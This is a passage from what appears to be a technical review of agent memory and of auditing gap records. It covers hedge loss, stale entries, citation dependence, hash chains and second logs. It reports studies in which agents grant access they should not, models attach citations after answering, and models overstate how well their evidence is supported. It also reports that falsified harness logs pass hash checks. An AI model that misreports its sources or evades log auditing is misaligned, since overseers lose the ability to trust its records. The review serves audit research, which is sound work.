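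Software refusals work best when an exact rule decides whether a step is allowed. On PM-Bench, a test in which agents must recognise from ordinary text when a planned task is due, Qwen3.6-35B scored 63% with only the conversation and 72% with a checklist. It scored 55% when software enforced its own judgement of what was due. Deciding whether passages are sufficient to answer a question also requires judging ordinary text, so a system that blocks every answer while its record lists a gap may block more good answers than bad ones.

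## What happens to doubt when findings are stored for later?

Many agents keep a long-term memory. After a conversation or search, a language model condenses the text into short entries, and software stores them. In a later session, the software retrieves relevant entries as evidence, as a RAG system retrieves passages. MemR3, described earlier, controls how an agent searches such a store, but the agent can only find doubt expressed in the original text if the model kept it in the entries.

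Suppose a user says, "We renewed the office lease last year. I think it was March." The system might store "The company renewed its office lease in March 2025." The year is a sound inference, but the entry doesn't show that the month was the user's guess. An agent that later uses the entry to work out when the lease expires has no reason to check the month.

### What the recording step removes

In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested this step with two memory products, mem0 and LangMem. One remark was a complaint about a coffee machine, with the aside that "Alice made admin last Friday". mem0 stored "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026." LangMem recorded it as happening "last week", which will mislead anyone who reads the entry a month later.

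Both products stored all five versions of the remark as a plain statement that Alice was an administrator. Kwon calls the remarks hedged, but none contains a word like "probably". These cases are therefore better evidence that the products leave out who spoke and the casual setting than that they leave out doubt. A smaller test with Zep, a memory service that stores facts as a graph, did use hedges. Zep stored "rumor has it" claims as plain facts for 11 of 12 people, but never did so with "probably" claims.

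The best evidence on explicit doubt comes from a follow-up, *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026), in which Kwon had models compress eight notes into 12 or 25 words. One note contained a claim with its source and certainty, either in brackets or in labelled fields such as "CERTAINTY: rumor". A reader model then judged whether the compressed text still expressed the doubt.

| Compressing model | Doubt survived, in brackets | Doubt survived, in labelled fields |
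|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.4% | 30.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.8% | 56.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 60 new claims | 13.1% | 28.6% |

Some of the losses were claims that went missing entirely. The word limits were severe, and Kwon found that labels helped only slightly when the limits were looser. Padding the bracketed note with extra text didn't help. Labels worked poorly when two sources disagreed, because the format had only one field for the source.

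Software can catch some of these losses by comparing each entry with the original conversation. *FACTWASH* (2026) describes seven such checks, including whether a date, a speaker or an "if" is missing from the entry. Hedges are harder to check because people express doubt in many ways. Kwon reports that automatic detection finds only about half of the lost hedges and attributions.

### Do agents respond to the wording or the source?

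Kwon then tested how the wording of an entry affects decisions. Five models acted as an access-control agent that could grant a request, deny it or pass it to a person. Alice was a "viewer", the lowest access level, but the memory entry described her as an admin. The table shows how often the agents granted access she should not have had.

| Wording of the entry | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
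|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "A user states" | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| False claim to come from the "system of record" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "Reportedly" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 68% |
| "Probably" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| "Rumor has it" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| "A user thinks" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

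The repeated 81% comes from the mix of requests. Agents that believed the entry approved every request within an admin's permissions and refused only those that needed the higher "owner" level.

Kwon concludes that agents respond to how confident the wording is and not to the source. The effect of wording is very large, but the evidence that the source doesn't matter is weaker. With the plain statement, agents already treated Alice as an admin at the highest possible rate, so attributing it to the "system of record" could not raise that rate. Naming an ordinary user as the source made Haiku more careful. "A user thinks" also worked better than "probably" on three models, although the two phrases differ in more than the source.

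The word "reportedly" had almost no effect. Kwon examined the written reasons for 19 grants of access by each of three models. GPT-4o-mini and Llama never treated the word as a sign of doubt, while Sonnet noted the doubt in 18 of its 19 grants but still gave access. GPT-5.4, a stronger model, did much better across hearsay wordings as a group, granting access 5% of the time, compared with 27–54% for the five models in the table.

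Confident wording can also make an agent too strict. When the entry called Alice a viewer but she was really an admin, all three models tested denied every legitimate request. In a second task, agents approved expenses against a remembered budget. The source again made no difference, and "probably" helped much less than in the first task, making only Haiku clearly more careful. A note that nobody had reconciled the figure nearly eliminated wrong approvals on all five models.

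### What restored caution

Labeling the entry "unverified" cut unauthorized grants from 72% to between 28% and 52% when mem0 had written the entries. The label also made some agents refer correct entries to a person, up to 74% of the time for Haiku. Telling the agents not to trust the entry stopped every wrong grant, but only because they then referred every decision to a person, even when the entry was correct.

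Kwon found two better remedies. The first was to instruct the model that writes the entries to keep any hedge or attribution. This cut wrong grants from 45% to 10% and raised referrals to a person from 35% to 70%, while agents still acted on entries based on confident, authoritative statements. The second was to give the agent another source to check, a staff directory. Three models then made no wrong grants and no referrals. The directory was always right and was labelled authoritative in the prompt, so this was an easy case.

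Labelled fields survive compression better than bracketed remarks, but agents partly disregarded a label when the sentence beside it sounded confident. The follow-up measured only whether a reader could still find the doubt, so it does not show whether an agent would act on it. Until someone tests both together, the safest entry probably states the doubt in both the sentence and a field: "The user thinks the lease renewal was in March; certainty: guess."

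### Storing several conclusions with probabilities

Another approach is to store the competing conclusions. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, describe a system called BeliefMem that keeps several candidate answers for each attribute, such as the month of the lease renewal, and gives each a probability. When new evidence supports a candidate, its probability p becomes

p′ = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ), up to a maximum of 0.99,

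where Δ is the strength of the new evidence, as estimated by a language model. The formula treats each piece of evidence as an independent chance to establish the conclusion.

BeliefMem's update rule suits repeated observations better than repeated guesses. Every new conclusion gets a probability between 0.7 and 0.9, so "I think it was March" enters at 0.7 even if the model assigns the remark only 0.4. If the user repeats the guess, the probability rises to 1 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.82, and a third mention raises it to 0.89, although nobody has checked the lease. If someone then says April, March drops to 0.25 whatever its earlier value, though the system keeps the older version.

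BeliefMem did well on the tasks that Liao and colleagues tested. In ALFWorld, the simulated household, an agent completed 59.9% of tasks with BeliefMem, 54.0% with the best competing memory and 22.4% without a memory system. On LoCoMo, the benchmark of long conversations, BeliefMem had a word-overlap score of 42.4 with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 35.2 for mem0 in the same tests and 41.0 in mem0's own published results.

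| Version of BeliefMem | ALFWorld, tasks completed | LoCoMo, word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 59.9% | 42.4 |
| All candidates, no probabilities shown | 51.8% | 28.5 |
| Only the most likely candidate | 28.7% | 22.6 |

Keeping the alternatives accounted for most of the benefit in ALFWorld, while the probabilities mattered more on LoCoMo. However, the version of BeliefMem with one candidate scored well below mem0 on LoCoMo, even though mem0 also stores single conclusions. Removing the alternatives may therefore have damaged BeliefMem in other ways, which would exaggerate the alternatives' value.

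The main drawbacks are the extra work of writing and merging entries and the storage needed for alternatives and old versions. Reading takes less work because the system shows at most four candidates per attribute, and Liao and colleagues report that it used fewer tokens per answer than its main competitors. They did not measure abstention. Their LoCoMo test covers four categories of answerable questions, and ALFWorld scores only completed tasks. They also describe the stored numbers as uncalibrated confidence scores.

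### Separating the kinds of absence

A schema is a fixed list of the fields that a record can have. Petrov, Gusak and colleagues (2026), in *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory*, describe xmemory, a product of their company that extracts such records from conversations and checks them before storing them. They argue that a memory should distinguish three situations that a text search tends to merge:

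| What the team said about a timeout setting | Kind of absence |
|---|---|
| "We never settled on a timeout" | explicitly unknown |
| "We ruled out 30 seconds" | explicitly rejected |
| Nothing | never mentioned |

The right reply differs in each case. An agent can report the first two as findings, but in the third it may need to search elsewhere.

It is less clear that xmemory distinguishes the three in practice. Its example prompt leaves a date empty if nobody mentioned one. But the system may also store an "explicit unknown" when a value fails its checks, or when a later schema change adds a field it can't fill from old conversations. A reader of the record then can't tell whether the user said "I don't know" or the software failed to extract an answer. A separate field for the reason would solve this. The lease example also needs a certainty field, since "March" is a valid month whether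 or not the user was guessing.

Storing findings in a schema takes more work than storing them as text, but reading them back takes less. Petrov and colleagues assume, rather than measure, that a schema record takes 10 units of work to write and 1 to read, compared with 3 and 6 for a text-based memory. With ten reads per write, the schema takes 20 units and the text-based memory 63, and the schema takes less total work from the second read onward. Someone also has to decide in advance which facts to store in the schema.

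On the company's own test of changing business records, xmemory had an F1 score of 97.1%, compared with 80.2–87.2% for four competing products. The test suits schemas because its designers built it around one. On insurance claims, xmemory extracted every record correctly for only 62.7% of documents, and an error at this stage affects every later answer that uses the record. Some questions were about absence, such as who was unemployed after a company closed, but there was no separate score for abstention.

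### What the store must write down at the time

When a stored entry changes, some information is permanently lost unless the system records it at that time. *Knowing the Store* (Mullick and Tüzün, 2026) gives the example of a user who plans a Saturday hike and then cancels it. If the store deletes the plan, a later agent can't distinguish a cancelled hike from one that nobody planned. If it keeps the plan without marking the cancellation, the agent may tell the user to pack for the hike.

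One proposal is a summary that the agent reads before it retrieves anything. It gives the number of entries that are active, superseded (replaced by a newer value), retracted or expired, and names the affected attributes without revealing their values. Identifying expired entries requires the store to record the date of the event as well as the date of the conversation.

To test the summary, Mullick and Tüzün asked 148 questions about three versions of a store: one with a valid entry, one with an outdated entry and one with no entry. The score is the chance that a model rates the risk of outdated information higher for a store that contains it than for one that doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5. When the summary named superseded attributes but gave only the number of retracted and expired ones, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.76 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.84. Naming all of them raised the scores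 to 0.88 and 0.91. A simple program that compared the question with the listed names also scored 0.88, so on short lists, what the summary recorded mattered more than the strength of the model.

Existing memory systems did not write this information down reliably:

- FR-Bank, from the same researchers, marked 5,968 entries as outdated when only about 102 were. It also left an obsolete statement active after 72% of the changes.
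- Mem0 overwrote old text, and 12.7% of its entries showed only that an update had occurred. The test did not check its separate history feature.
- A-MEM stored 23,186 links between notes, none of which led to a note in this installation.
- Graphiti, the software behind Zep, had no way to mark a retraction in this setup.

On a larger set of questions, replacing an accurate summary with one from FR-Bank's own records lowered Haiku's score from 0.82 to 0.71 and GPT-4.1 mini's from 0.73 to 0.60. All the stores contained synthetic data. Mullick and Tüzün scored only the judgement about the store, so it is still unknown whether a better summary leads to better answers or abstentions.

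A store should also keep enough of the source to check an entry later. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) examined entries that their cited passages did not fully support, and found the missing support elsewhere in the earlier history for nearly 60% of them. The facts were often sound, but the citations covered too little of the source to confirm them. Repeatedly condensing old entries is also risky. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), some agents eventually did worse than the same agents with no memory.

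### Well sourced and no longer true

An entry can cite its source correctly and still be wrong because the world has since changed. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) describes how a newer record can withdraw what an entry states while the link to the original source stays correct. Tamper-evident storage doesn't help, since it can show only that nobody altered the entry.

Similarity search doesn't reliably separate current facts from outdated ones. "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies" match a question about the cyclist's current team roughly equally well. In tests on real facts that had changed, *StaleBench* (2026) found that the search returned the outdated version 53% of the time. Sorting the results by date puts the newer entry first but doesn't remove the older one.

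Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, tested the effect of that older entry. They gave two open models 74 questions, each with four numbered statements, and told them that higher numbers were newer. The current fact appeared either with three unrelated statements or with two unrelated statements and the outdated fact. Including the outdated fact reduced accuracy from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. In all 50 errors, the model gave the outdated answer.

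An earlier version of the prompt allowed Qwen2.5 to reply "UNKNOWN", which shows what happened to abstention:

| Statements shown | Current answer | Outdated answer | "UNKNOWN" | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current fact and three unrelated | 39 | 0 | 34 | 1 |
| Outdated fact, current fact and two unrelated | 9 | 27 | 38 | 0 |

The conflict produced 27 outdated answers but only four more abstentions. The model already abstained on almost half of the questions when nothing conflicted, so its caution was misplaced. The test probably exaggerates how much old entries influence the model, because the "current" facts were invented and often absurd, such as Harare being the capital of France, while the outdated answers often matched what the model remembered from training. With a real change of address, the model would not have a memory from training that favored the old entry.

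Hiding old entries avoids this conflict but can make questions about retractions harder to answer. FR-Bank hides superseded and retracted entries by default, and Mullick and Tüzün report that it passed only 5% of such questions in that configuration. Poikarayil and colleagues suggest keeping old entries but marking them inactive, though their experiment did not test this.

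## How can records of known and missing evidence be audited?

Suppose an agent answers "1969" to the Parasite question and leaves its gap record behind. The record listed Bong Joon-ho's year of birth as missing after the first search and as established after the second. An auditor who reads the record later can check four things:

- **Support:** does the birth passage really give 1969 as Bong's year of birth?
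- **Absence:** when the record listed the year as missing, was it absent only from the search results, or from the whole collection?
- **Dependence:** did the agent answer "1969" because of the record, or would it have given that answer anyway?
- **Integrity:** has anyone changed the record since the agent wrote it?

A record can pass any of these checks and fail the others, and each requires different information.

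### Does the passage support the entry?

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGap*, describe an automatic checker that reviews each step of an agent's search. A language model first checks that the step concerns the right subject and property. It then looks for a sentence in the passages that could support the agent's claim. A smaller model decides whether that sentence implies the claim, contradicts it or does neither. The checker reports one of three kinds of gap, each with its own repair. For the entry "Bong Joon-ho was born in 1969", they might look like this:

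| Gap | What the cited passage contains | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted claim | a different year of birth | withdraw the claim |
| Irrelevant evidence | only the film's award | search again |
| Missing bridge | Bong directed the film, but no year | search for the connecting fact |

Human annotators labelled 181 steps from 82 multi-hop questions. About 71% of the steps that StepGap flagged had a gap, and it found 73% of the gaps, for an F1 score of 72.0. Since 59% of the steps had a gap, a checker that flagged every step would score higher, at about 74. StepGap's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to steps with and without gaps, was 60.6%, where chance is 50%. It therefore does better than chance, but not by enough for an auditor to rely on it alone.

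Only nine steps had a missing bridge, the gap that partial retrieval often leaves. The annotators also agreed least about this type of gap, with a kappa of 0.43, compared with 0.70 for whether a step had any gap (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). StepGap flagged at least one gap on 12 of the 13 questions that the agent answered correctly. Ji and colleagues interpret these 12 correct answers as lucky, but false alarms would produce the same result.

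*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) helps a person do the checking. It copies the transcript of an agent's session and splits it into messages, tool calls and results. A language model groups these into larger units and draws labelled links between them. For example, an action "uses" or "produces" a file, and a finding "supports" a claim. A reviewer starts from the final claim and follows the links back to the original records. In the Parasite example, the path would run from the answer to the entry "born in 1969", then to the search that returned the birth passage, and then to the passage itself.

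In one case study, a coding agent added a function to a software library and reported that its tests passed. LEDGER's graph separated the first test run, which covered the function's main behaviour, from a later test for an error that the agent had handled after that run, so the reviewer could see which test supported which part of the claim.

The evidence for LEDGER consists of two such case studies, with no accuracy figures and no study of reviewers, so it is unknown whether the graphs make reviews faster or more reliable. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the model may draw wrong or incomplete links, so a reviewer can use a "supports" link to find a passage but still has to read it.

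### Was the missing item really missing?

An entry for a missing fact has no passage for the auditor to open. If the record lists Bong's year of birth as missing, the birth passage could have been in any of three places:

| Where the birth passage was | Is the "missing" entry right? | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| In the search results, but the agent overlooked or dropped it | no | every passage that each search returned |
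| In the collection, but no search returned it | only about the results | the queries, and access to the same version of the collection |
| Not in the collection | yes | grounds for believing that the auditor's own search was complete |

In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents lose evidence they have already found. They used claims for which human annotators had identified the evidence, so they could trace that evidence from the collection to the verdict. For each claim, an agent built on a 9-billion-parameter model searched either all of Wikipedia or a large archive of web pages. It then chose a "packet" of up to eight passages, which the same model read to reach a verdict.

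| Claims from | Claims assessed | Agent came across complete evidence | Final packet held complete evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (Wikipedia) | 66 | 48 | 43 |
| FEVER 2.0 (Wikipedia) | 62 | 50 | 42 |
| AVeriTeC (web pages) | 99 | 9 | 4 |

The agent came across complete evidence for 107 claims but kept it for only 89. A gap record written from the final packet could have listed facts as missing for the other 18 claims, even though the agent had already come across them. One ordinary search without an agent did better: it found complete evidence for 120 claims and kept it for 115. The AVeriTeC figures are rougher because they measure whether the agent reached each cited page, not whether it found the relevant text.

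A verdict of "not enough information" can also be wrong when the model has all the evidence. In a separate test with small collections, the system gave this verdict on 34 claims that the annotators had marked as supported or refuted. The packet contained the complete evidence for 33 of them. The model abstained on 15 of these, and checking software overruled its definite verdict on the other 18. For the claim "35% of revenue goes to states", the software mistook "states" for a verb and required evidence about who had made the statement. A gap record should therefore note whether the model or a software rule declared the gap.

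To check "missing" entries, an auditor needs a log of every query, every passage returned, the cut-off, and the version of the collection. Discarded passages matter most, because they may contain the fact listed as missing. MemR3 removes passages from later prompts, but they can still be audited if the software saves them elsewhere.

Checking the collection takes more work. The auditor can run new searches, including exact searches for Bong's name, but finding nothing proves absence only if the search was complete. Developers can test an agent beforehand by deleting a passage without telling it and checking whether the record lists the gap, much like the deletion test on clinical notes.

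### Did the answer depend on the record?

An agent can write its record after it has already chosen an answer. For example, a model might produce "1969" as Bong's year of birth from its training, then find the birth passage and list it as the source. The entry would be true and well supported, but it would mislead the auditor about where the answer came from.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a model can be led to cite a different source. Qwen2.5-7B answered questions from five passages and cited one passage for each sentence. The researchers then copied four words from the answer into a passage the model had not cited and ran the question again. In one case, the model had correctly cited an article about Heath Ledger for the fact that he played the Joker. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary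 of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead, although the article was still there.

Citations moved for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, and for 2.9% on a set about web pages. Khan and Bhuyan conclude that the model writes its answer first and then attaches a passage that looks close enough. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that citations depend partly on matching words. The added words also put part of the answer in the cartoon passage, so citing it was a less obvious mistake than it seems.

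Rewarding correct answers during training didn't solve the problem. Three search agents trained from the same model moved their citations about as often, although the test may have been too small to detect differences below about seven percentage points. All the models received fixed passages, so the results don't cover agents that choose their own searches.

ProvenAI tests dependence more directly. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, remove one retrieved document at a time, have the model answer again, and calculate an influence score:

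influence = 0.8 × change in the answer's words + 0.2 × change in the citations

Each change has a score from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). A document's verdict depends on this score and on whether the original answer cited the document.

| | Influence at or above the threshold | Influence below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | used | hallucinated citation |
| Not cited | uncited influential | low influence |

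If the agent still answered "1969" in the same words after the birth passage was removed, that passage would probably count as a "hallucinated citation". The term is misleading, because the passage exists and gives the right year. The model may have learned the year in training, or another passage may have contained it. Removing every passage that gives the year would help distinguish these explanations.

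The question in the published example is whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model answered correctly and cited exactly the two documents it should have, but the removal test classified one as used and the other as a hallucinated citation. Of the eight uncited documents, it classified seven as influential and one as having low influence. Faizan and Alharthi conclude that citations can look perfect while other documents influence the answer.

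Another possible explanation is that the small model simply reworded its reply whenever its input changed. The mean influence was 0.97 out of 1, so removing almost any document changed nearly all the words or citations. If that mean covers all ten documents, even the two below the threshold scored at least 0.65. A control that made a harmless change, such as reordering the documents, would show how much of the score reflects rewording. Faizan and Alharthi turned off the removal test in their full run of 7,405 questions because it requires about eleven model runs per question, so they can't say how common such gaps between citation and influence are.

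An auditor could adapt this test to a gap record by changing an entry and leaving the passages alone. If the auditor changes Bong's year of birth back to missing, an agent that relies on the record should search again or abstain. Correcting MemR3's records by hand made its answers more accurate, so its answers did depend on the records. Other agents may not rely on their records in this way, since the procurement agents described earlier sometimes repeated steps that their own ledger marked as done.

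### Has anyone changed the record?

Software can make later changes detectable with a hash chain. Nakrani (2026), in *AuditWeave*, describes a small software library that does this for AI workflows. Applied to the Parasite record, it would work as follows:

1. A hash function turns the first entry, "year of birth: missing", into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, and even a one-character change gives a different one.
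2. The software computes the second entry's code from its text, its position in the record, and the first entry's code. Each later code likewise depends on the one before it.
3. An auditor recomputes all the codes in order and compares them with the stored ones.
4. If someone has changed "missing" to "established" in the first entry, its code no longer matches. Replacing that code as well would break the link to the second entry.

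In 2,000 trials, Nakrani edited, reordered, deleted or inserted entries, and the check detected every change. Recording takes about 22 microseconds per entry, so speed is not a serious obstacle. However, someone who controls the storage can change an entry and recompute the whole chain, which can be detected only if an outside party holds a copy of the latest code.

A hash chain can prove that a record is unaltered, but not that it was true when the software wrote it. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* with a coding agent's harness, the software that runs the agent and writes its log. They added a hash chain, then made the harness leave out one of the model's replies in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

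Omissions also happen by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, saved logs that were missing tool calls in 19 of 28 runs. For example, when the model requested several tool calls at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection.

Careful reading did not reliably expose false records. Dai and colleagues made one subtle change in each of 115 logs and asked people and models whether the logs had been altered.

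| Reader | Altered logs flagged | Unaltered logs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |

The models also overstated how much of their evidence rested on anything beyond the agent's own words. When they labelled the passages they had cited from the logs, they put this share 18 to 55 percentage points too high. An auditor who uses a model to read the logs should therefore not rely on its assessment of how well supported its conclusions are.

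A second log worked much better. It recorded the messages between the harness and the model, and the harness could not write to it. Comparing the two logs exposed 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. For a search agent, the search tool could keep such a log of queries and results, which an auditor could also use to check the "missing" entries.

Claim receipts protect against a different problem, in which a genuine citation is attached to the wrong claim or run. In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) create a receipt for each claim that links its exact position in the answer, the quoted passage, the version of the source, and the logged steps that led to the answer. An auditor can replay the receipt by reloading the stored files and recomputing the codes, without rerunning the agent. Replaying receipts detected 1,275 of 1,280 swaps. When the researchers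 removed the check for a particular connection, replay detected only 2% to 6% of the swaps that targeted it.

Like hash chains, receipts do not show that a passage supports a claim. The basic version includes a separate support test, but a claim passes if at least half of its words appear in the passage. "Bong Joon-ho was born in 1959" would pass against a passage that gives 1969, because six of its seven words match. In one experiment, the system rejected all 144 receipts with altered contents but accepted all 16 unsupported claims written with matching words. A stricter test that looks for conflicting details wrongly accepted 7.3% of unsupported claims on a separate set of 384 examples. Hu and colleagues assume that the software recording the run does not falsify its records.

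### What should an auditor conclude when the record is silent?

If the log doesn't contain the information needed to settle a question, the auditor should return "unknown" instead of passing or failing the agent. *AgentEval* (Gao, 2026) describes an evaluation system that does this for simulated business tasks, such as refunding an order. Of 32 runs, two stopped because of a technical error. The other 30 resulted in 23 passes, 2 failures and 5 unknowns.

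Of the 30 runs, 25 were decided. The success rate is 23 / 30, or 76.7%, if every unknown counts as a failure, and 28 / 30, or 93.3%, if every unknown counts as a pass. Reporting only the decided runs would give 92% and hide this uncertainty.

The range of 76.7% to 93.3% shows only how much the unknown labels could change the total. Gao warns that it does not bound the true success rate, because the five unknown runs had no definite result. In those runs, the agent asked the user a question and never received a reply, and the correct outcome depended on that reply.

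The same calculation does give a true bound when an outcome exists but the evidence is missing. Suppose an auditor checks 30 "established" entries. The passages support 23 entries and do not support 2, and the software has lost the passages for the other 5. Each of those 5 entries either had support or did not, so between 23 (76.7%) and 28 (93.3%) of the 30 entries had support.

Gao tested this kind of bound on 192 simulated retail tasks with known results, of which 187 (97.4%) succeeded. After Gao hid the evidence for half of the tasks, the calculated range for the success rate was 47.9% to 97.9%, which contained the true rate but was too wide to be very useful.

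Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argue that auditors should decide in advance what would settle a claim. They should specify the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records they need and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. For a search agent, the claim might be: "In March, the agent never gave a definite answer while its gap record listed a missing fact." There are then three possible verdicts:

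- **Contradicted:** reliable records show at least one such answer.
- **Supported:** the records cover every answer given in March, and all of them followed the rule.
- **Undecidable:** anything else, in which case the auditor names the missing record.

One counterexample can contradict the claim, but the agent's own log can't support it, no matter how many good entries it contains. The log for March would look the same if the agent had also given an answer that broke the rule and never logged it, so an auditor who sees only the log can't justify a verdict of "supported". A hash chain doesn't help, because an entry that the agent never wrote breaks no links. The auditor needs an independent record, such as the chat server's log of every answer sent to users.

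A missing entry can show a violation only if the record that should contain it is complete. In a constructed example, a firm requires a person to approve every email with an attachment that its agent sends outside the firm. The auditor finds no approval for one such email, but the firm has lost the approval log for that hour. Zhao and colleagues treat the email as undecidable and report the lost log as a separate failure. Reporting the lost log is important because a firm could otherwise avoid bad verdicts by losing its logs.

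The format of a record can also make a question impossible to answer from that record. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a record has no field for a fact that a rule requires, logging more events cannot settle whether the agent followed the rule. For example, if a gap record does not store the time of each entry, an auditor can't tell from it whether the agent marked Bong's year of birth as established before or after answering. MemR3's notes omit the source passage, so an auditor who has only those notes cannot check whether the passage supports them.

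### Which methods have been tested on gap records?

None of these papers tests its method on the entries of a gap record. StepGap and the fact-checking study come closest because they examine multi-step searches for evidence.

| Method | Check | What researchers tested it on |
|---|---|---|
| StepGap | support | steps in multi-hop searches |
| LEDGER | support | two sessions with a coding agent |
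| Tracing by Pavlíček and colleagues | absence | searches by a fact-checking system |
| Khan and Bhuyan's planted words | dependence | cited answers from fixed passages |
| ProvenAI | dependence | one cited answer |
| AuditWeave | integrity | artificially altered log entries |
| Claim receipts | integrity | agent logs and cited claims |
| Second log by Dai and colleagues | integrity | logs from coding agents |
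| AgentEval | silent records | simulated business and retail tasks |
| Auditable claims | silent records | a constructed example, with no experiment |

The integrity methods should transfer easily, because a hash chain works the same way whatever the entries contain. The absence check is less certain to transfer, because it requires knowing which passages contain the missing facts. Pavlíček and colleagues already have suitable data. In their test with small collections, the agent listed an open question at the end of 31 of 100 AVeriTeC investigations, although every collection contained all the evidence the annotators had used. They did not check whether those open questions were real gaps.
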